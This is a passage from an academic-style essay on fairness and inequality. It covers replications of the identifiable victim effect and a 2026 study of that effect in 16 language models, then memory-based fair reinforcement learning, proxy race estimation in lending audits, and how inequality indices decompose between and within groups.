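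Small experiments are unlikely to detect an effect of this size. With about 30 people in each group, as in the first study about Rokia, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least about 0.7. Having the same chance of detecting a d of 0.10 would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. Small studies that report an effect are therefore likely to exaggerate it, and an average of published results will be too high if studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

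Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs of this publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with a much larger sample and hypothetical donations. Identification explained almost none of the variation in what people said they would give (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

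In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online. They found no effect of identifying the victims or of showing one child instead of eight, and no sign that identification mattered more for a single child. People did offer less to identified Russian children than to identified American ones, so the experiment could detect a modest difference in generosity.

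Maier and colleagues may have found no effect because they used imaginary donations, whereas Small and colleagues had collected cash. A promise costs nothing, so people may promise generously whoever the victim is. But this can't explain Majumder and colleagues' result, because the study they repeated had also used imaginary donations. The response scale is a more plausible explanation there. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, whereas the American participants in the replication had to choose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. They offered about $3 on average, and in one condition 36% chose the maximum, which left less room for identification to raise donations. The replication also used slightly distorted pictures.

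A large experiment with real money and no low cap on donations would be a better test. For now, the evidence is compatible with a small effect under favourable conditions, such as an appeal for cash with a photograph of one child, but it no longer supports the large, general effect that the early studies suggested. The preference for one victim over many may be more robust. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found negative effects of larger victim groups, but Majumder and colleagues found no such difference.

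### Sixteen language models

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) adapted these experiments for 16 language models from nine companies and collected 51,955 usable answers. In most of the experiments, the prompt told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then described either one child, such as Rokia, or a crisis affecting millions.

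In the first of ten experiments, models gave an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones, a gap of only 27 cents. The pooled d was 0.22, about twice Lee and Feeley's estimate for people. Values of d for individual models ranged from 1.56 to −0.85, with negative values meaning that statistical victims received more. Raiyan ran each model at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, a model almost always picks the most probable word.

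| Model | Identified | Statistical | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
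| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B reversed their preference when only the temperature changed, so it would be a mistake to say either has a settled attitude to identified victims. The pooled result also depends on temperature. At 0.7, the setting used in about three-quarters of this experiment's trials, the effect size (d) was only 0.10.

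The $5 limit distorts the results in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct always gave the maximum, which hides any preference they might have had. Leaving them out raises the pooled d to 0.27. The limit can also inflate d, which divides the difference between conditions by the variation in answers, because answers clustered at $5 vary very little. In one condition of a later experiment, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct reached a d of 6.37, mainly because nearly all its donations to identified victims were exactly $5. Even without a ceiling, repetitive answers make small differences look large, as with Claude Opus 4.6, whose d of −0.30 reflects a difference of five cents.

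Raiyan suggests that training models to be helpful strengthens the effect. The main evidence is that LLaMA 3 70B had an effect size (d) of 1.38 after instruction training and 0.47 before it. The two versions of the smaller LLaMA 3 model can't be usefully compared, because the trained one always gave $5 and the untrained one often gave no readable answer. GPT-5.2 also had extensive training of this kind but favoured statistical victims overall, so the hypothesis needs more evidence than one pair of models.

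### Reasoning, teaching and personas

Asking people to think analytically reduced their donations to Rokia. Raiyan used three kinds of instruction to test whether asking models to reason before answering would do the same.

| Instruction | Identified | Statistical | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
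| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction nearly tripled the effect, even though it told models to consider how many people they could help and the most effective use of the money. Raiyan proposes that each step of the reasoning builds on the emotional tone of the one before, but hasn't yet checked this against what the models wrote. The utilitarian instruction, which mentioned lives saved per dollar and total welfare, removed the gap mostly by raising donations to statistical victims. Arithmetic and teaching had made people less generous, but this instruction didn't have that effect on models. However, an instruction to maximize total welfare comes close to telling the model which answer to give.

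People who read the lesson about the identifiable victim effect gave less to Rokia. Models that read it gave identified victims the same as before and statistical victims 18 cents less, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. The reduction fell on the opposite group from the one in the human study, though Raiyan treats it as a version of the human result. The models nearly always knew of the effect when asked about it, so knowing about it doesn't prevent it. For the same reason, results on *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find triggers such as identifiable-victim appeals in news stories, don't show whether a model that spots such an appeal would resist it.

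When models had to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions of people, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. The number of victims may explain part of this preference, since average donations in another experiment fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Unlike the students in Kogut and Ritov's study, models given a full description increased their donations slightly more for a group of eight (from $3.13 to $3.59) than for a single child.

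In all but the first experiment, models were instructed to answer "as a person would" in a behavioural economics study. Their answers may therefore reflect what they expect people to do. They may also have recognised Rokia from the original study. Personas can greatly affect how much models give. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave another player 49.1% of its money on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. Raiyan's models also had no money to lose, so their answers may not predict how they would allocate a real aid budget.

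Raiyan collected the data in March and April 2026 and did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 or GPT-5.5. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether the promise of a donation to a good cause biased those three models' numerical estimates, but how they treat identified victims is still unknown.

### Causes and justifications

Jenni and Loewenstein point out that whether the identifiable victim effect is defensible depends partly on its cause. If photographs and life stories cause it, a government that followed it would be letting media coverage decide who receives aid. If it arises because people respond to the proportion of a group that is saved, officials could make almost any programme look urgent by choosing a small enough group. Either explanation would make our strong feelings about Jessica or Rokia weaker evidence that identified lives matter more.

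Moral arguments based on concentrated risk are less vulnerable to this criticism, because none of these experiments isolated the effect of concentrating risk. All of Kogut and Ritov's children would die without the drug, whether or not students saw their pictures, so a contractualist would say each had the same strong claim. Even in the yogurt scenarios, each customer's chance of dying was about 1% either way, as far as anyone could tell. A relevant experiment would keep the expected number of deaths and the description of the victims the same, and vary only whether a few people faced a large risk or many faced a small one. The results would still show only what people prefer or, for models, how they answer given their training and the prompt.

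When donors give more to Rokia than to statistical victims, we also can't tell which amount is the mistake. Small and colleagues note that there is no correct amount to give, so donors could become consistent by giving more to statistical victims or less to Rokia. The people they taught gave less to Rokia, a form of levelling down. They suggest that appeals featuring one victim may do more good than their inefficiency implies, if donors would otherwise give less or nothing. A charity can use one child's picture to raise money for thousands without believing that her life matters more than theirs.

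## What must an agent's world model contain to track these values?

To act on a distribution-level value, an agent needs a world model that represents the facts the value depends on. A model lacks necessary detail if it represents two situations in the same way even though they differ in value. For example, if a model contains only the total amount of a good, the agent can't distinguish an equal distribution from an unequal one with the same total.

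### The least that each value needs

The table lists the minimum information an agent needs to score a situation by each value. A model with less information could represent the two situations in the last column identically.

| Value | What the model needs | Two situations that differ in value |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | The sum of people's levels | Six people with a total of 180; six people with a total of 120 |
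| Inequality at one moment | A list of levels, without names | (10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50); six people at 30 |
| Equality over whole lives | Each person's levels at different times | Two people exchange good and bad fortune halfway through life; they never exchange |
| Equalized odds | The number of people with each combination of group, true outcome and decision | Flags are equally accurate in both groups; they are less accurate in one |
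| Ex ante fairness | Each person's expected level | An even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80); (80, 20) for certain |
| Ex post equality | The probability of each possible list of levels | An even chance of (80, 80) or (20, 20); an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80) |
| Extra weight for identified lives | What the evidence shows about each person's risk | Five unknown people out of a million will die; a test has revealed which five |

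An agent can measure inequality at one moment from a list of people's levels without knowing whose they are, because of anonymity, which means that swapping two people's levels doesn't change the result. For some indices, it doesn't need the full list. It can calculate the standard deviation from the number of people, the sum of their levels and the sum of the squared levels. An agent that learns about people one at a time has no such shortcut for the Gini coefficient, because the gaps between a new person's level and the others depend on everyone else's exact level.

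To compare whole lives, an agent's world model must track each person's identity over time. In Temkin's example of the two servants of God, one servant is blessed and the other is miserable in every year, whether or not they change places after forty years. If they do change places, their lives are equal overall, but the model can represent this only if it tracks which servant is which.

To track group fairness, the model must record how predictions and true outcomes overlap within each group, as well as the totals of each. Suppose that two groups of ten people each contain five who will reoffend, and that a tool flags five people in each group. If four of the flags are correct in one group and only one is correct in the other, the false-positive rates are 20% and 80%, even though both groups have the same number of reoffenders and flags. The true outcome, which demographic parity ignores,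 is often the hardest fact to obtain. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

An agent needs different information to judge ex ante fairness than to judge ex post equality. It can tell whether Carlie and Dave have equal prospects by comparing each person's own chances, without knowing whether their fortunes rise and fall together. It does need to know about that connection to judge how unequal the result is likely to be, although it can ignore who ends up ahead. An egalitarian who cares about both, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve recommend, therefore needs the probability of every outcome, including who gets what. An ex post prioritarian needs only each person's own chances, because the rule adds up a separate term for each person.

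The last row requires the agent to represent evidence as well as the rest of the world, because a test can change the score without changing who will die. If objective chances matter, the model must instead record whether anything has already settled who will die.

### Scoring a state and acting on it

An agent may need a more detailed model to improve a state than to score it. Suppose the agent can give 20 units to everyone over 65, and only one of the six people is that old. The payment lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.241 to 0.15 if that person is A, at level 10, but raises it to 0.3 if that person is F, at level 50. The unlabelled list is enough to calculate the coefficient before and after the payment, but the agent can't predict the effect without knowing the age of the person at each level.

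Fan and colleagues give an example with an even larger difference. One of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent must then give 1 to every user but one. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, one user has 2 and another has nothing, so the geometric mean is zero. With ten users, an agent that doesn't remember who received the first reward scores 0.1 on average, whereas one that remembers always scores 1. An unlabelled list of rewards wouldn't help, because it contains a single 1 and nine zeros whoever received the first reward.

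The model doesn't need names when an action's effect on people depends only on their levels. For example, if a tax takes 10% of all income above 30 and nobody changes their behaviour, the old list of incomes is enough to predict the new one. The effects of most policies also depend on facts such as age, health or address, and the model has to link those facts to levels.

### Fairness with a memory

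In Fan and colleagues' example, the agent has to remember one earlier event. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of being fair over a series of decisions. It compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country ends up with 40,000 either way, but the first plan leaves B without vaccines for the first two months.

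Alamdari and colleagues use a *status vector*, which has one number for each person or country, to summarize how well the history so far has treated each of them. For the first plan, the vectors at the end of each month are (20,000, 0), (40,000, 0), (40,000, 20,000) and (40,000, 40,000). *Long-term fairness* depends only on the last vector, so the two plans are equally fair by that measure. *Periodic fairness* depends on the vectors at regular intervals. The monthly gaps under the first plan add up to 80,000, compared with zero under the second. One can also assess fairness after every step, or whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

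A single fairness score for each month can leave out which country was ahead. Suppose the first plan runs again, but with B going first. The gaps in the second round are as large as those in the first, so adding them up gives 160,000. But A was ahead in the first round and B in the second, and we might think these advantages cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues allow for this by adding up how far each country is above or below the average at each point. Over the two rounds, this comes to zero for both countries. To calculate it, the agent must keep track of which country each number belongs to from one month to the next.

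In their main example, an agent hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children. The children eat the doughnuts immediately, so the present state contains no record of how many each child has had. A status function is *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state, so the doughnut count is not Markovian. The agent can make it Markovian by adding a memory to its model, consisting of a finite set of possible entries and a rule for updating the entry after each step.

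Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory suffices exactly when the status function is *value-regular*. This means that the function has finitely many values and that, for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can read the history one step at a time and determine whether it leads to that value. If the condition holds, the memory can run all of these machines side by side, and exactly one will accept the history. Conversely, any finite memory that always gives the right status vector is a machine of this kind.

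When an agent shares 24 doughnuts among three children, there are 2,925 possible tallies of how many each child has received so far, so a finite memory is enough. If the doughnuts never run out, the tallies can grow without limit, and no finite memory can represent every possible tally. Choosing who gets the next doughnut can then require less memory than scoring the distribution. For example, if all three children are always present, an agent that gives them doughnuts in turn needs to remember only who had the last one.

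Whether an agent with finite memory faces an ordinary learning problem also depends on how it combines its assessments over time. If it adds up a score from each step, standard reinforcement learning can treat the score as a reward. Alamdari and colleagues' method, FairQCM, learns faster by reusing experience. The tally doesn't affect who comes to the counter, so when the agent gives B a doughnut at a tally of (3, 2, 2), it can also work out the score for doing the same at (3, 4, 2).

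They tested the method in a simulation of a bank with four customers, two in each of two groups. Customers in one group began with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and those in the other with a 90% chance. At each of 40 steps, each customer had a 90% chance of applying, and the bank chose one to receive a loan. Repaying raised a customer's credit score by 0.1 and defaulting lowered it by 0.1. The fairness score at each step was minus the difference between the two groups' loan totals so far. The simulation heavily penalized lending to someone who hadn't applied and missing a 10% profit margin.

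FairQCM kept the groups closest to equal, and every method reached the profit target. But all the methods had some form of memory, so the simulation doesn't show how a bank without one would have done. FairQCM's memory held only the difference between the two groups' totals, which is all the fairness score requires. If one customer in each group received 20 loans and the other received none, the final difference would still be zero. A bank that also cared about inequality between individuals would need a separate tally for each customer.

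### Forgetting the past

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) argues that complete tallies of what each person has received become unmanageable when an agent runs for a long time. If a person can receive at most 1 unit per step, their tally after 10,000 steps can be anywhere from 0 to 10,000. Recorded to the nearest 0.1, that tally has about 100,000 possible values. For n people, there are about 100,000ⁿ possible combinations, and the number keeps growing as the agent runs.

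Their solution is to shrink the old tally by a factor γ, which is below 1, before adding the latest amount:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here Zₜ is a person's tally after step t, and uₜ is what they receive at that step. An amount from k steps ago counts for only γᵏ of its original value. Even someone who receives the maximum every time therefore has a tally below

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, so about 1,000 entries per person are enough however long the agent runs. Each amount loses half its weight after about 69 steps. If γ = 0.9, the limit is 10 and the half-life is about 6.6 steps.

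Recording averages instead of totals leads to the same problem, because the agent needs to know how many steps an average covers to update it, and that number also grows without limit. Suppose two people have each averaged 0.5, one over 10 steps and the other over 1,000. If both then receive 1, their averages rise to about 0.545 and 0.5005. Kumar and Yeoh prove that discounting the past solves this problem too, because it keeps the effective number of steps below a fixed limit.

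A discounted tally can have infinitely many possible values even when it is bounded, so by Alamdari and colleagues' theorem no finite memory can store it exactly. Rounding makes the memory finite but the tally less accurate. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1 after every step and γ is 0.99, the errors can add up to as much as 5 units.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the three approaches on an allocator that gave out two items at each step among ten recipients. Two recipients usually gained more from an item than the others, so an allocator that looked only at the present would tend to favour them. Without a memory, inequality was high in episodes of every length. With complete tallies, the allocator did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than without a memory. With discounted tallies, it could keep the Gini coefficient low even in the longest episodes. The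 best value of γ depended on the welfare function. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's amounts together, but raising the lowest tally required 0.99.

The experiment supports discounting as a practical method, but it leaves open whether agents with complete records can be fair over long periods. It used one learning algorithm and a million training steps, which is only 100 episodes at the longest length. One method Alamdari and colleagues tried stores only how far each person is ahead of whoever has the least. Those numbers would stay small as long as the agent was fair, but nothing guarantees that it will be fair.

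Discounting past allocations also changes what counts as fair. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. Suppose she has received 1 unit at each step, and the agent now gives each unit to whoever has the lower tally. With complete tallies, Bob gets the next ten units. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. If the tallies are instead discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, hers is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he overtakes her after five units.

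Discounting is only a rough remedy, because it depends on how long ago something happened and not on why. Suppose Bob had been there from the start and the agent had ignored him. His tally would still be zero and Alice's would still be 10, or 6.5 with discounting, so neither kind of tally shows whether Bob was neglected or arrived late. An agent that should compensate people only for neglect also needs to record when each person joined. Kumar and Yeoh accept that complete records are especially relevant in areas such as health care and education funding, where correcting past disparities is important.

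### Why a mean or a Gini coefficient is an ambiguous target

Even an agent with a detailed model may have a goal that refers only to a summary, such as "raise the mean by 5". In research on causation, the standard example of the problem with such goals is total cholesterol. The two main kinds of cholesterol are LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some early experiments that used diets to change people's total cholesterol found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it.

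Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain this with invented figures. Total cholesterol is medium if either LDL or HDL is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is then 80% if LDL is high and 10% if HDL is high. In the population as a whole it is about 48%, so setting everyone's total to medium could greatly raise or lower the rate of disease. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when specifying the value of a variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would give a single figure for whichever diet or drug the researchers used.

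The mean of a distribution is ambiguous in the same way. The table shows three ways to raise the six people's average level from 30 to 35.

| Change | New levels, A to F | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 5 | 15, 25, 35, 35, 45, 55 | 0.206 |
| A gains 30 | 40, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50 | 0.151 |
| F gains 30 | 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 80 | 0.325 |

If the numbers stand for well-being, a utilitarian considers all three changes equally good because they produce the same total. Spirtes and Scheines call an effect *determinate* when it is the same no matter how someone sets the aggregate. With a fixed population, the effect of the mean on total well-being is determinate, but its effect on inequality is not. If the numbers stand for income, the instruction is ambiguous even for a utilitarian, since 30 units may do A much more good than they would do F.

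Using the Gini coefficient as the target doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, which gives a Gini of 0.3, and the target is 0.2. The agent could raise the poorer person's income to about 17.1, cut the richer person's to about 23.3, or give each of them 12.5. The second method is levelling down, and the third leaves the gap between them at 30. *Parallel Trends as a Spectrum* (2026), a paper on estimating the effects of policies on whole distributions, also points out that equal gains lower the Gini coefficient without narrowing the gap.

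An agent can even lower the Gini coefficient by removing someone from the population. *“COVID-19 and income inequality in OECD countries:” A methodological comment* criticizes a proposal to improve public health by reducing the Gini. If the person with the lowest income leaves a population with incomes of 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient falls from about 0.148 to 0.071. But the share of people richer than the person with an income of 3 rises from a third to a half, so that person may feel more deprived.

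An aggregate's effects, and even whether it has any, can depend on how the agent changes it. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a model with two pairs of variables that have opposite causal directions. For example, one person's income might affect their health, while another person's health affects their income. Paying the first person more would raise average income and, as a result, average health, so income seems to be the cause. Treating the second person's illness would raise average health and, as a result, average income, so health seems to be the cause.

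An agent that learns from past policies can't assume that its estimates will apply to new ones. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) shows that any claim about the effect of changing an aggregate assumes some way of changing its parts. One of its examples is education, which researchers often measure in years, although different kinds of schooling may affect pay differently. Suppose that a year of one kind raises pay by 10% and a year of another by 2%. If a past reform added nine years of the first kind for every year of the second, researchers would estimate that a year of education raises pay by 9.2%. A new policy that added equal amounts of both would raise pay by only 6% per year of education.

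One response is to specify how the agent may change the aggregate. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how an intervention on a summary works at the lower level. If doctors change total cholesterol only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the total may be an adequate guide. An instruction to "raise the mean by 5 by giving everyone 5" also specifies how the distribution changes. But to write such an instruction, someone has to decide who should gain, and the mean doesn't determine that.

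### When group labels are missing

Sometimes the agent can't obtain the detail it needs. US lenders must not discriminate by race, but credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore guessed it from surnames and addresses, and one of these analyses supported a $98 million fine against a car loan company. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how these guesses distort the measured gap between groups.

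Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poorer one has the reverse. The usual method assigns each person to the more likely group for their address, so it counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group a. Chen and colleagues propose a weighted method, which counts each person there as 70% a member of group a and 30% a member of group b. The first two banks in the table come from their paper, and the other two show what happens when a bank favours group a within each neighbourhood.

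| Bank | Approved in group a (richer, poorer area) | Approved in group b (richer, poorer area) | True gap | Most likely group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 70%, 20% | 80%, 30% | 10 points | 46 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 80%, 40% | 60%, 20% | 36 points | 48 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 80%, 80% | 40%, 40% | 40 points | 16 | 6.4 |

The usual method overstates the gap at the first three banks and understates it by more than half at the fourth. The weighted method is exact for the first bank, which treats neighbours alike whatever their group. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted method's error depends only on how differently a bank treats people from different groups who share an address or other proxy. The method therefore understates the gap at banks 3 and 4, the two that discriminate against group b. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation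 when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also concludes that discrimination beyond what the observed features explain necessarily biases the weighted method.

The records don't contain enough information to determine the true gap in approval rates between the groups, so a better formula can't solve this problem. Bank 3 approves 74% of applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 26% in the poorer one. A bank that approved both groups at those same rates within each neighbourhood would produce the same records, but its true gap would be 19.2 points instead of Bank 3's 36. The records are compatible with any gap from 92 points in favour of group a to 12 points in favour of group b, depending on which applicants were approved. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that the gap generally can't be determined from proxies alone.

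Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. When race was guessed from location alone, the usual method overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method understated them. The usual method exaggerated the gaps more when it required 90% confidence to assign an applicant to a group than when it required 50%, and the 90% threshold left out 63% of applicants.

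The direction of the error also depends on the type of analysis. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) studies audits that use regression, which estimates the gap between groups after allowing for other differences between applicants. When these audits use guesses instead of people's actual race, each group's estimate becomes a mixture of several groups' results. This pulls the estimates towards the majority group's and shrinks the measured gaps, even if most of the guesses are correct. In some data, it can also produce signs of unfairness where there was no discrimination.

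## What changes when the groups within a population are redrawn?

Regulators who have to guess applicants' race still know which groups they want to compare. The choice of groups can matter as much as the data. Regrouping the six people closed the gap between their group averages without changing anyone's level, and other regroupings can reverse a gap.

### Splitting inequality into two parts

An inequality index is *additively decomposable* if total inequality is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's average. For the mean log deviation,

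MLD = Σₖ (nₖ/n) MLDₖ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) ln(μ/μₖ)

where group k has nₖ of the n people, an average of μₖ and an internal mean log deviation of MLDₖ. The table applies the formula to the six people from 10 to 50.

| Partition | Group averages | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high: {10, 20, 30} and {30, 40, 50} | 20 and 40 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Mixed: {10, 30, 50} and {20, 30, 40} | 30 and 30 | 0.118 | 0 |

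The between-group share of inequality is 50% in the low-and-high partition and zero in the mixed one. Dividing groups further never lowers the between-group share. If we split the low group into {10, 20} and {30}, and the high group into {30} and {40, 50}, the share rises from 50% to 82%. If each person is a separate group, it reaches 100%.

Few inequality indices split exactly into within-group and between-group parts. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, proved that the mean log deviation is the only scale-invariant index that does so with population shares as weights, and that the Theil index is the only one that does so with income shares. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived the whole class under weaker conditions. Its scale-invariant members form a one-parameter family that includes both of these indices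 and the square of the coefficient of variation. The share of inequality that lies between groups depends on the index. In the low-and-high partition, it is 50% for the mean log deviation, 57% for the Theil index and 60% for the squared coefficient of variation.

A weaker requirement is that total inequality can be calculated from each group's size, average and internal inequality. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, showed that the only additional indices that meet this requirement are transformations of those that split exactly. One is the Atkinson index with ε = 1, which equals 1 − e^(−MLD).

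### Why the Gini coefficient doesn't split

The Gini coefficient depends on the gap between every pair of people, including pairs from different groups. In the mixed partition, the group averages are equal, so the between-group part is zero. But the gaps between members of different groups still add up to 140 of the total 260. Gaps within the groups account for only 0.111 of the Gini of 0.241. The other 0.130 arises because the groups' ranges overlap, and it belongs to neither the within-group nor the between-group part. In the low-and-high partition, the ranges don't overlap, so this term is zero.

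The overlap term also makes the Gini fail *subgroup consistency*. This condition requires overall inequality to fall when inequality falls in one group without rising in any other, as long as group sizes and averages stay the same. In the following example, the Gini falls in both groups but rises in the whole population.

| | Incomes before | Incomes after | Gini before | Gini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
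| Group 1 | 10, 20, 60 | 7, 27, 56 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| Group 2 | 14, 15, 16 | 15, 15, 15 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Everyone | All six | All six | 0.332 | 0.347 |

The gaps within group 1 shrink slightly. But the person who moves from 20 to 27 and the person who moves from 10 to 7 both end up further from the people at 15, and only comparisons across groups show this.

Such a case can arise only if inequality indices can disagree about the change. If every change within a group were a Pigou-Dalton transfer, it would also be one in the whole population, and the overall Gini would have to fall. Here the poorest person in group 1 loses money, and the group's mean log deviation rises from 0.270 to 0.312, so the rise in overall inequality would not surprise anyone who uses that index.

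*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains why decomposable indices always pass the test. When group sizes and averages are fixed, the between-group part and the weights are fixed too, so only inequality within the groups can change the total. The Atkinson indices also pass. The handbook describes the same problem for poverty, where a measure might show poverty falling in each of two regions but rising nationally. Some poverty measures avoid this by averaging the regions' poverty levels, weighted by population. They need no between-group part because they compare everyone with the same poverty line rather than with a regional average.

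### What the "between" part can mean

Researchers often interpret the between-group part as the inequality due to differences in group averages. In *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, Komarova (2026) tests this interpretation graphically for three people, two of whom form a group. She asks, among other things, whether the between-group part depends only on the averages, is never negative, and is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

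The difficulty is that there are two ways to calculate it. We can give everyone their group's average and measure the inequality that remains, or we can subtract the weighted inequality inside the groups from the total. The two methods agree if an index splits exactly with the chosen weights. Otherwise, subtraction can give strange results, as it does here with population weights:

- If the pair have 10 and 50 and the third person has 30, both averages are 30, but the Gini leaves 0.074 "between" the groups.
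- If the pair have 30 and zero and the third person has 30, the averages are 15 and 30, but the Gini leaves nothing between them.
- With the same incomes of 30, zero and 30, the Theil index leaves −0.057.

The Theil result is negative only because the weights are wrong for that index. Komarova concludes that the right kind of decomposition probably differs from one measure to another. She also discusses a way to split the Gini that Heikkuri and Schief published in 2026. Its parts always add up to the total, but it starts from different axioms. Its within-group part can change when a group's share of all income changes, even if the members divide that share in the same proportions.

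Even when an index splits exactly into within-group and between-group parts, equalizing the group averages need not reduce inequality by the between-group part. In the low-and-high partition, suppose a government raises every income in the low group by half and cuts every income in the high group by a quarter. Both averages become 30, and the mean log deviation falls from 0.118 to 0.059, a drop equal to the between-group part. If the government instead takes 10 from each person in the high group and gives 10 to each person in the low group, both groups become {20, 30, 40} and the index falls to 0.039. A target of equal group averages is therefore ambiguous, like a target for the mean, because meeting it removes half of the inequality in the first case and two-thirds in the second.

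### Inequality between and within countries

The same method can divide income inequality among all the world's people into inequality between countries and inequality within them. Milanovic's *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (2024) gives one of the longest series. The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021) gives another, based on income before most taxes and transfers. The table shows the between-country share of global inequality in each series.

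| Source and index | 1820 | Late twentieth century | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milanovic, mean log deviation | 17% | 81% (1988) | 55% (2018) |
| Milanovic, Gini | 35% | 91% (1988) | 78% (2018) |
| World Inequality Report, Theil | About 10% | Over 55% (1980) | About 30% (2020) |

In all three rows, differences between countries grew greatly as Western Europe, North America and later Japan industrialized, then shrank as incomes rose in China, India and other parts of Asia. In Milanovic's figures, the within-country part of the mean log deviation fell from 0.38 to 0.27 between 1910 and 1980, but total inequality rose from 0.72 to 0.95 because the between-country part nearly doubled. Since 1988 the within-country part has risen from 0.19 to 0.32, while the total has fallen from 1.00 to 0.71. His figures before 1988 use national output per person and later ones use household surveys, so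 comparisons across that break are less reliable.

The sources disagree about whether most inequality now lies between countries or within them, and much of the disagreement probably comes from how they count the rich. Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner (2025), in *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, explain that household surveys tend to miss the highest incomes and so understate inequality within countries. The World Inequality Database adjusts for this and for the gap between surveys and national accounts. Garcia Rojas and colleagues prefer unadjusted surveys because the adjustments require strong assumptions, especially in poorer countries, where tax records are rare. The choice of index also affects the result. Milanovic's two figures for 2018 are based on the same incomes, but the between-country share is 23 percentage points higher with the Gini than with the other index.

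Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, attribute about 70% of global inequality in consumption in 2000 to differences between countries. They project that the share due to differences within countries will exceed half by the mid-2030s, although they describe it as already above half in the title of their chart.

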